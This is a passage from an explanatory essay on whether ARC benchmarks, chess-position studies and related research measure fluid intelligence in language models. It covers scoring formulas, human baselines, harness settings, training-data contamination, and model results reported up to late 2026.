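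Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so its value is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.5. The second has priors of 0.6 and needs experience of 0.3, so its value is 0.5. The first is therefore three times as intelligent on this task, despite their equal skill. The full formula would make the gap larger, because it also lowers the difficulty for a system that starts closer to the solution.

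Nobody can calculate these values for a real system, because Chollet defines difficulty, priors and experience by the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task, and no general method exists for finding it. He offers the definition as a guide to designing tests and accepts that other definitions may be equally valid.

Psychologists compare matrix scores among people they assume have had similar opportunities to learn, without adjusting for what each person already knew. Adjusting for prior knowledge should leave the ranking of such people much the same, but it could greatly change the ranking of language models, whose training data differ and are often secret.

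### Core knowledge and the grid tasks

Since nobody can measure a system's priors directly, ARC tries to make them equal by requiring only knowledge that every test-taker should have. Chollet took his list of that knowledge from core knowledge theory in developmental psychology, which holds that people are born with some basic knowledge of the world.

| Core knowledge | What an ARC task may require |
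|---|---|
| Objects | Seeing that touching cells form one thing, that it continues behind another thing, or that it stops on contact |
| Goals | Treating the two grids as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as finding a short path |
| Numbers | Counting up to about ten, comparing amounts, or sorting by size |
| Geometry | Recognising symmetry, rotation, straight lines, or inside and outside |

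Chollet acknowledges that psychologists do not know exactly which knowledge is innate, and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

Each task has about three demonstrations, each showing an input grid and the output grid that the task's rule produces from it. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to build the whole output grid, including working out its size. The original version allows three tries, and an answer with even one wrong cell is marked wrong.

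The task below is an invented one. The letters R, G and B are colours, W is a wall, and dots are empty cells.

| Example 1 input | Example 1 output | Example 2 input | Example 2 output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R · · W · | R R R W · | · · · · · | · · · · · | B · W · · |
| · · · · · | · · · · · | G · · · · | G G G G G | · · · W · |
| B · W · · | B B W · · | R · · · W | R R R R W | R · · · · |

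In the first example, each coloured cell fills the gap between itself and a wall. In the second, where there is no wall, the colour continues to the edge of the grid. The rule is that colour spreads to the right from a coloured cell until it reaches a wall or the edge of the grid. In the test, the top row becomes B B W · · and the bottom row becomes R R R R R. The middle row has no coloured cell, so it stays the same. Someone who inferred a rule from the first example alone would leave the bottom row unchanged and fail.

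Unlike Raven's test, ARC has no answer options for a solver to work backwards from. Five types of rule cover almost all of Raven's advanced items, whereas Chollet gave every ARC task its own rule. He wrote most of the tasks by hand because a developer could figure out how a task-generating program worked and then solve everything it produced.

### From puzzles to games

ARC now has three versions, and the original set of 1,000 tasks is called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded, maintains all three and runs competitions. It divides the evaluation tasks into sets by who can see them. Anyone can study the public set. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private set but sends it to companies' models over the internet, which creates a small risk of a leak. It uses the fully private set only to test competition entries. Scores on different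 sets are not comparable, because the sets can differ in difficulty and developers can prepare for the public one.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the winner of a 2020 competition on the first version of ARC solved 20 per cent of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of prewritten operations. Between them, that year's teams solved 49 per cent, mostly with similar programs, so almost half of the tasks were vulnerable to brute force. Language models grew more than 10,000 times larger over the next few years, but the best score on ARC was still only about 34 per cent in early 2024.

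Scores rose once systems began to adapt to each task during the test, either by training briefly on its demonstrations or by reasoning at length. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on the semi-private set at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88 per cent at about $20,000 per task. These costs do not affect the result of Chollet's formula, which includes information but not computing power, though he mentions that one could add a term for it.

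ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. In one task, the solver must cut out a framed part of the grid, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole that matches its shape. In others, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, or the rule changes with the context. Carpenter and colleagues had found that people make more errors on Raven items with more rules, and models also made many more errors on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The released version of o3 solved 53 per cent of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 3 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2.

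ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, described in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or even the goal. The grid changes only when the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers added basic physics and recognizing purposeful agents to the list of core knowledge, and left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys.

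The games address a weakness Chollet saw in his original test, which gives the solver all the evidence at once. In real problem solving, people often have to form a hypothesis and then do something to test it. However, the games also require exploration and planning, so a player can fail for reasons other than poor reasoning. This makes them a less direct test of fluid intelligence (Gf) than the puzzles were.

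Twenty-five of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. ARC Prize deliberately made the public ones easier, and many of the hidden games work in ways that do not appear in the public set.

### What people score

Chollet first tested ARC-AGI-1 on three people with high IQs, who worked separately and solved every task between them. *Fast and flexible* (2021) reports that people solved an average of 84 per cent of 40 tasks. Every task was solved by at least one participant, and 65 per cent of the tasks were each solved by more than 80 per cent of participants.

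In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2025) tested more than 1,700 people across all 800 public ARC tasks. On average, people solved 76 per cent of the training tasks and 64 per cent of the harder evaluation tasks. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) describes two further experiments with 260 people and 75 ARC problems. The published data include a log of each person's actions, so other researchers can study how people reach an answer as well as whether it is right.

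ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a human score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which means that each task was solved by at least two testers. A typical person scores lower. Suppose a test has three tasks, and Ann solves tasks 1 and 2, Ben solves 2 and 3, and Cara solves 1 and 3. Every task has two solvers, but each person scores only 67 per cent.

Chollet and Knoop's team tested 407 members of the public, who solved 62 per cent of the test grids they attempted. For the tasks that went into ARC-AGI-2, the success rate was 66 per cent, or 75 per cent when the team aggregated the results by task. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize gave 66 per cent as the average person's score.

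*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the technical report implies an average human score of only about 53 per cent on the semi-private set. It also points out that the way tasks were selected inflates human scores. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there is still a 26 per cent chance that at least two succeed and the task enters the test. The testers' success rate on that task would then be at least 22 per cent, twice the true rate.

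According to the post, the leaderboard's human score of 98 per cent for ARC-AGI-1 came from one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is much harder for people, although its human score of 100 per cent might suggest that it is slightly easier.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people at a test centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They could play each game only once, with the same information that the models get. ARC Prize again calls the games "100% solvable" because at least two people finished each one. In the published records of the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. The completion rate is probably lower for the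 hidden games, which are harder.

### Whether ARC measures fluid intelligence

When Chollet released ARC, he wrote that its validity was "not established" and called for large studies of people. Success rates like those above cannot establish its validity, because they do not show whether the people who solve the most ARC tasks also have high Gf. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people ARC tasks and established tests of Gf. A strong correlation would be the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl recommend, and would support treating a person's ARC score as partly a measure of Gf.

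In the ARC-AGI-2 study, people's performance had no clear relation to their occupation, mathematical background, programming skill or self-rated ability at puzzles. Chollet and his co-authors infer that the tasks measure general problem solving instead of specialised skills. But people who reason well also tend to do well at mathematics, so a good test of Gf should show some relation to mathematical background. The study may have found none only because self-reports are crude.

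Arkoudas and Batzoglou raise a broader objection in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They argue that ARC tests perceptual abstraction and visuospatial reasoning, such as seeing that a shape is symmetrical, but not conceptual abstraction. A full measure of Gf would also need verbal and numerical problems. A high correlation with Raven's test would not answer this objection, because that test is figural too. Kvist and Gustafsson's results make the objection plausible, since Raven's test loaded on visual processing as well as on Gf.

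The objection applies differently to language models, which usually receive an ARC grid as rows of numbers. A person sees at once that a group of red cells forms a rectangle, but a model has to work this out from the positions of identical digits. A model may therefore fail because it has trouble finding the objects, or succeed without anything like human vision.

Evidence from people would also reveal little about what a model's score predicts. Chollet originally argued that a program able to solve ARC should be useful for a wide range of human tasks, partly because people's scores on similar tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks, though he called this highly speculative. People's scores are predictive because their abilities correlate with one another, and researchers would have to show separately that the same is true of models.

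A solver that produces one correct grid may have learned the underlying rule, or it may have found a shortcut that works for that grid. In Chollet's terms, the demonstrations are the experience and the rule is the new skill, which the solver should be able to use again. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore examines whether models that do well on ARC-AGI-1 can apply an inferred rule in closely related ways. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly recommends changing a task in controlled ways to see whether the solver's behaviour changes only when the rule does.

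### Model scores up to December 2026

Models now score close to the maximum on the first two versions of ARC, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists models by entry date.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
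| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2 | 61.4 | 10.05 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

On ARC-AGI-2, the best models score well above the average human tester, whether that average is taken as 66 or 53 per cent. ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the best models. Many of them score exactly 98.5 per cent, which suggests that they fail on the same one or two tasks. These scores don't show how much of the models' success comes from training on similar puzzles, but the ARC-AGI-3 technical report argues that such training probably helped on both tests.

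Smaller systems that compete for prizes on the private tasks have scored much lower. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on artificially generated puzzles.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. In March 2026, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.5 per cent, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Six months later, GPT-6 scored almost 100 per cent. But the table also shows that Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solved 96.5 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored only 2.55 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Either the games require abilities that the puzzles do not, or something about the way models play them holds some models back. Evidence from OpenAI's models suggests that the second explanation accounts for much of the gap.

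### How the games are scored

A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes, which ARC Prize treats as a measure of how much experience the player needs. For each level, the score is

(human actions / player's actions)²

The human figure for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If the median is 10 and a model needs 20, the model gets 25 per cent for the level. If it needs 100, it would get 1 per cent, but ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median. A model that uses fewer actions than the median gets extra credit, up to a cap, which can make up for a slow level elsewhere in the same game.

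Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. A model that matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 per cent. If it had needed twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would have scored 10 per cent. A low score can therefore mean either that a model solved almost no levels or that it solved a fair number with many actions.

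A score of 100 per cent means the player finished every game about as efficiently as the median person who completed each level. Most people would score far lower because they do not finish every game. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public set.

Thinking does not count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves, or simulate many possible moves in text, without lowering its score. People can also think before they act, but the human testers had to stop after 20 to 30 minutes per game.

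### What the model remembers between moves

At launch, ARC Prize connected models to the games with simple software, called a harness, to avoid crediting a model for the ingenuity of people who write harnesses. ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game and should win, and the harness passed each of the model's visible replies on to the next turn.

Early tests supported this concern. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness after studying a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game, but stayed at 0 on a different one. The high score shows that the model could read the grids and send valid moves. The zero suggests that the harness contained strategies suited to only some games.

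In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the simple harness handicapped its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol does much of its thinking in private text, which the harness deleted after every move. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The model could still see recent moves and its short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

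OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. With these settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about one sixth as much text. The official score of 7.8 per cent came from the semi-private games.

News reports such as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 per cent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. That comparison is unsound because Opus 5 had played the harder semi-private games. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that he accepted general settings available to every customer and not developed for ARC, but not a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that using different settings for different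 companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, with visible notes only (%) | Harness that keeps private reasoning and summarises (%) |
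|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap between the harnesses is large at every level. More reasoning mostly helped with the standard harness, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct so much at each turn, but it made little difference with the other one.

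Keeping private reasoning may not explain the whole gap. At the lowest setting, the model should have had little or no private reasoning to keep, yet its score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. Better handling of long records probably accounts for much of that rise. ARC Prize changed both at once, so its results cannot separate their effects.

The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so a score for "GPT-6 Astra" is ambiguous unless the harness is also named. The higher score seems more appropriate for a comparison with people, because human testers remembered what they had thought a moment earlier. If a person lost every thought after each move and had only their own notes to go on, a psychologist would not treat a low score as a measure of their reasoning alone.

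ARC Prize defends the standard harness on other grounds. It gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. This ability is reasonable to test, but the score then depends on note-taking as well as fluid reasoning. ARC Prize now reports each model's results with both harnesses. The table of results up to November does not show which harness produced each score, though GPT-6's 99.95 per cent clearly came from the second.

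In another trial, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the guards' movements and a third to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad. Rodionov (2026) reports in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that coding agents have reached the ceiling on the public games. He warns that the result applies only to those games, which were already public when the model came out.

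### Fewer moves than people

With the harness that kept its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. In its notes, GPT-6 Astra described objects, rules and planned moves in a compact shorthand it had made up for the game.

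This is strong evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar rules from few observations, at least in games of this type. It does not fully measure intelligence under Chollet's definition, because the number of actions reflects only the experience a player gains during the game. The formula also divides by priors, and nobody knows how much GPT-6 Astra had already learned about similar games. If its developers had trained it on thousands of them, it might need few moves because it had little left to learn. ARC Prize tries to limit this by making the hidden games different from the public ones, but developers can still train on a wide range of invented games.

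People are still more efficient by other measures, including cost. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is seldom true outside a game. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could test whether AI systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations, but it does not appear to have published a plan for ARC-AGI-4. Self-improvement and open-ended innovation would be even further from fluid intelligence as psychologists measure it, and it is not obvious what a human baseline for them would be.

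## Separating reasoning from recall in language models

A common explanation for the uneven performance of language models is that they have a lot of crystallized intelligence (Gc) and little fluid intelligence (Gf). On this view, a model passes an exam because its training text contained so much similar material, and fails at tasks its training did not cover. High ARC scores cannot rule this out, because outsiders do not know how many similar puzzles the models trained on. Some researchers have therefore measured how much worse models do at one kind of task as the material becomes less familiar.

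### The "mostly crystallized" interpretation

The fullest statement of this view is *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It describes a continuum from shallow rules of thumb, which work only in familiar situations, to a general understanding that lets someone invent a method for almost any problem. According to the post, training is much better at producing the rules of thumb, so a model is far weaker on new problems than a person with the same skill on familiar ones. The post does not claim that models merely repeat text. Its author once expected that a human-level score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, would mean human-level general intelligence, but models reached that score while remaining mediocre at many other things.

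If the view is right, models should improve mainly where developers can get more relevant data. Programming and mathematics should advance fastest, because software can generate problems and check the answers, but the gains should carry over poorly to other fields. Models should also have more trouble with long, open-ended projects, because there are few examples to train on. The post suggests tests such as having a model play a chess variant in which controlling the centre of the board is a mistake, or removing a principle from a model's knowledge and seeing whether the model can work it out again.

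The author also gives evidence against the view. Models have become much better at chess since 2023, although the number of chess games in their training text probably changed little. They also do better when they reason for longer, which is hard to explain if they only apply simple rules of thumb. Older models often failed riddles reworded to make the usual answer wrong, while newer ones detect the change. The author puts the chance that weak fluid intelligence will seriously slow AI progress at about 20 per cent.

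### Whether Cattell's division fits a model

According to investment theory, people use fluid intelligence (Gf) to acquire crystallized intelligence (Gc). Nobody has time to learn everything, so among people with similar opportunities, those who know a lot have probably also reasoned well. A language model trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge is a poor guide to how it will handle a new problem.

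A model also starts with no fluid ability to use for learning, because its weights are initially random. Training it to predict text gives it both factual knowledge and the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt shows that *blik* becomes *blikka* and *tarn* becomes *tarnka*, a model can work out that *sord* becomes *sordka* without any change to its weights.

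Further training on problems with checkable answers can teach a model habits such as testing a result or trying a different approach. These habits resemble Gc because the model learned them, but the model can use them on problems it has never seen, which is supposed to be the role of Gf. Hebb noticed that people similarly keep ways of thinking that they once needed intellectual power to acquire.

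*Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaces Cattell's definitions with ones that suit machines better. It defines crystallized intelligence as how well a system does with very little thought, such as a single pass through its network, and fluid intelligence as how much better it does when it uses its full capacity for thought. This improvement is easy to measure, since many models have a setting for reasoning effort. But it does not separate reasoning from recall, because a model could use the extra thought to follow a memorised procedure, as a pupil does in long division.

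### Holding the task constant

A model's vocabulary score may be higher than its matrix score for many reasons, so comparing the two reveals little about recall. A better method is to keep the task the same and vary how far the material is from the training data, as researchers have done with altered alphabets. If the score drops as the material becomes less familiar, the model was relying on something specific to the familiar material.

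To use this method, researchers need some idea of what the model has seen, but developers rarely publish their training data. The familiar and unfamiliar versions of a problem must also be equally difficult for a solver who remembers neither. Chess meets the first requirement unusually well. Large databases record which positions have occurred in real games, and the number of possible positions grows so fast that most games soon reach one that nobody has recorded.

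### Chess positions near and far from known games

In *Trapped in the Past?*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used this property of chess to compare models on three sets of 500 positions. They estimated familiarity from a database of 2.7 million games between strong players.

| Set | How the researchers produced the positions |
|---|---|
| Familiar | They took opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in the database. |
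| Intermediate | They played random legal moves from the starting position and kept positions that are not in the database. |
| Unfamiliar | They placed the kings and up to ten more pieces per side at random, and kept valid positions that are not in the database. |

The intermediate positions still look like the early part of a game, so general advice about openings can help, but the unfamiliar ones don't resemble anything sensible players would reach.

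Each model received a position as a line of text and had to recommend a move. The researchers scored the move with Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person:

loss = value of the position before the move − value after it

The loss is measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value, and cannot go below zero. If a position is worth 150 to the player before a move and 20 after it, the loss is 130. A loss under 10 means the move was about as good as Stockfish's choice, and a loss well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as being checkmated.

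The models had to write each move in two notations. These are the results for the second one, which closely match those for the first:

| Model | Average loss, familiar | Average loss, intermediate | Average loss, unfamiliar | Legal moves, unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 | 893 | 989 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 514 | 849 | 32 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 | 35 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 | 88 |

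Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 played the openings fairly well, but on the random positions about two-thirds of its moves were illegal, and its legal moves were no better than random ones. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings, with average losses rising from 14 to 729 and from 35 to 830. Claude's result is partly an artefact, because a length limit cut off 40 per cent of its answers on the random positions. Those answers had begun with written reasoning, against the instructions. Without them, its share of illegal moves falls from 72 to 54 per cent.

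Pleiss and colleagues also found that newer models had improved much less on unfamiliar positions than on familiar ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss fell by 70 per cent on the familiar set, 11 per cent on the intermediate set and 6 per cent on the unfamiliar set. They take this as a sign that each generation mostly adds to models' stored knowledge. However, they made this comparison with GPT-5's reasoning set to the minimum, and reasoning is one of the main differences between recent models and GPT-4o. At the moderate setting, GPT-5's loss on unfamiliar positions was about a third of GPT-4o's.

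### What more reasoning changed

Moderate reasoning helped GPT-5 on all three sets, but Pleiss and colleagues argue that it works mainly by making better use of stored knowledge. One of their reasons is that the average loss on unfamiliar positions was about 16 times the loss on familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times with moderate reasoning. The ratio grew because GPT-5 became nearly perfect on the familiar positions. The difference between the two losses, which is how the study defines the gap, shrank from 782 to 278.

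Their other reason is that reasoning was less efficient on unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 produced about 3,400 tokens (words or parts of words) for each familiar position and 17,000 for each unfamiliar one. Per 1,000 tokens, its loss fell by 22.5 per cent on the familiar set and 3.8 per cent on the unfamiliar set. But a loss cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so even perfect play on every unfamiliar position would have given a figure of only 5.9 per cent. The figure will be low for any problem that takes many tokens, however well the model solves it.

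How much fluid intelligence these results show therefore depends on the definition. Thinking reduced GPT-5's average loss on random positions by about 550 centipawns, so the model showed a good deal of fluid intelligence if the term means the improvement that comes from thinking. But Pleiss and colleagues define it as how well a model plays in unfamiliar positions, and by that definition GPT-5 was still weak, losing nearly the value of a bishop on an average move.

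It is unclear whether unfamiliarity caused the losses, because the random positions also differed in how often the player to move was in check, meaning that their king was under attack. Any move that leaves the king under attack is illegal. The player to move was in check in 54 per cent of the random positions, 3.4 per cent of the intermediate ones and 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. A player who never looked for checks would therefore break the rules far more often in the random positions than in the familiar ones.

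Being in check accounts for nearly all of GPT-5's remaining illegal moves. With moderate reasoning, it proposed illegal moves in 22 per cent of the random chess positions where it was in check and about 1 per cent of the others. Weaker models also proposed many illegal moves when they were not in check. GPT-4o did so in 52 per cent of the random positions and 33 per cent of the intermediate ones.

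The quality of legal moves is harder to interpret. Random positions depend mostly on calculating immediate threats, whereas long-term planning also helps in openings, and Pleiss and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. Its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 across the three sets. This suggests some positions are harder even for an expert program, although random positions also differ from the games it trained on.

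Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the positions, but they expect that people would choose weaker moves in the random ones and still follow the rules. They cite a study by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices had to spot double checks, where two pieces attack the king at once. Both groups made errors less than 1 per cent of the time, even when letters replaced the usual symbols for the pieces. But the models had to find a legal move from a line of text, which is harder than spotting one pattern on a board. A fairer comparison would give people the same line of text and no board.

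### Grid puzzles with adjustable rules

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, took a different approach with a benchmark called DRE-Bench. Its puzzles look like ARC tasks, but programs generate many versions of each one by changing a single quantity, such as how far an object moves. A model that has understood the rule should be able to solve all the versions. The 36 tasks fall into four levels, which the researchers based on a psychologist's ranking of the rules in reasoning tests. These are some of the scores, as percentages of puzzles solved:

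| Level | What the rules involve | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Size, number, shape | 51.2 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 57.9 |
| Spatial | Moving, rotating, mirroring | 9.9 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 62.8 |
| Sequential | Categories, sorting, planning | 7.6 | 44.1 | 28.9 | 35.6 |
| Conceptual | Gravity, reflection, expansion | 0.0 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models remain far from true fluid intelligence. The drop in scores from level to level is weak evidence for this, because the levels do not measure how much the puzzles differ from the training data. The hardest level depends on physical concepts, which arguably makes it a less pure test of fluid intelligence than the easier ones. Scores also vary widely within a level. At the spatial level, o1 solved 93 per cent of the rotation puzzles and 7 per cent of the symmetry puzzles. Without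 human scores, it is unclear whether people would find the levels harder in the same order.

Comparing scores on different versions of a single rule is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 solved between 85 and 95 per cent of the puzzles in which an object moves up, down, left or right, so it seems to have a general grasp of movement. Claude 3.7 solved 95 per cent when the object moved down but only 44 per cent when it moved right. Both rules are equally simple, but in a grid written as text, moving down puts the same digits on a later line, while moving right changes their place within a line. Claude's skill evidently depended on something about the format. On the planning puzzles, most models failed once a solution needed two steps, and o1 spent more time on the harder puzzles without solving them.

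In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why GPT-4o solved only 19 of 100 ARC tasks. They identified six simple operations that make up most ARC rules and wrote 100 puzzles for each. GPT-4o solved 98 per cent of the puzzles for recolouring an object and 96 per cent for filling one in, but only 15 per cent for copying, 13 per cent for moving, 12 per cent for mirroring and 2 per cent for scaling.

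Wu and colleagues then wrote puzzles that combined moving with copying, and GPT-4o solved 2 per cent of them. This is the rate to expect if GPT-4o succeeds at moving 13 per cent of the time and at copying 15 per cent, and the two are independent (0.13 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02). Wu and colleagues infer that models are bad at combining skills, but the result gives no sign of an extra difficulty in combining them.

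Other experiments suggest that GPT-4o's scores also depended on how the researchers described the grids and the order in which the model wrote its answer. When the grids were described in words and coordinates instead of rows of digits, its score for moving an object rose from 13 to 53 per cent. It solved 28 per cent of the mirroring puzzles when the mirrored copy belonged on the right and 13 per cent when it belonged on the left. The model writes each row from left to right, so in the second case it has to write the reflection before the original.

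Wu and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on the simple operations. Its score rose from 1 to 78 per cent on scaling and from 2 to 27 per cent on mirroring, but it solved only 2 of the 100 ARC tasks, compared with 5 before training. By Gulliksen's criterion for coaching, the model had learned the exercises and nothing more general. The drop from 5 to 2 is small enough to be chance, but the training clearly had no large benefit.

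Wu and colleagues describe left-to-right writing as an intrinsic limitation, but a model can get around it by working out the whole grid before writing its answer. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. The best models now solve almost all the tasks in the first version of ARC, so the weaknesses these studies found were not permanent features of language models. It is less clear whether newer models overcame them by reasoning better or by training on more puzzles.

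### Knowledge coverage on ARC

The organisers of ARC suspect that training on similar puzzles explains part of the improvement. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge. They think current methods can reliably automate a type of task if the training data cover the field well enough and the answers can be checked. They add that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way, but offer no comparison with people to support this.

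Models receive ARC grids as digits, and the organisers' prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its written reasoning on one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. It is very unlikely to have guessed both, so its training data almost certainly included ARC material.

This is a subtler form of contamination than memorising the answers. Even if the private tasks have never leaked, they may be similar enough to the public ones that they contain little new to a model trained on many puzzles of that kind. Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not developers intend it. They cannot say how much it raises scores. The colour code is one example from one model, and knowing which digit is green does not reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

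The same report describes CompressARC, a system that solved some ARC puzzles with almost no prior knowledge. It has only 76,000 parameters, far fewer than any useful language model. It starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20 per cent of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but only 4 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. A system can therefore solve at least some ARC puzzles without having seen others like them.

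Chollet and colleagues wrote their report before ARC-AGI-3 launched. GPT-6's nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games counts against the idea that models can reason only about things very close to their training data, although GPT-6 may have trained on similar games.

### Open problems and ordinary research

A model cannot recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Mathematical discoveries, which became frequent in 2026, are therefore some of the best evidence that models do more than retrieve answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, includes two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

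A new proof can still depend heavily on knowledge. Mathematicians build proofs from known techniques, and if a model has learned more techniques than any one person, it can try combinations that nobody has thought of. Companies announce their successes more readily than their failures, so outsiders cannot tell how many problems a model attempted for each one it solved, which makes it hard to judge how reliably models find new proofs. Still, each success required a proof that was not in the training data.

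Mathematics also meets both of Chollet and colleagues' conditions, since its published literature is enormous and software can check many proofs. The discoveries show that models do more than recall, but they don't rule out that models reason well mainly in fields where they have had a great deal of training.

Results from other kinds of work fit this narrower claim. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

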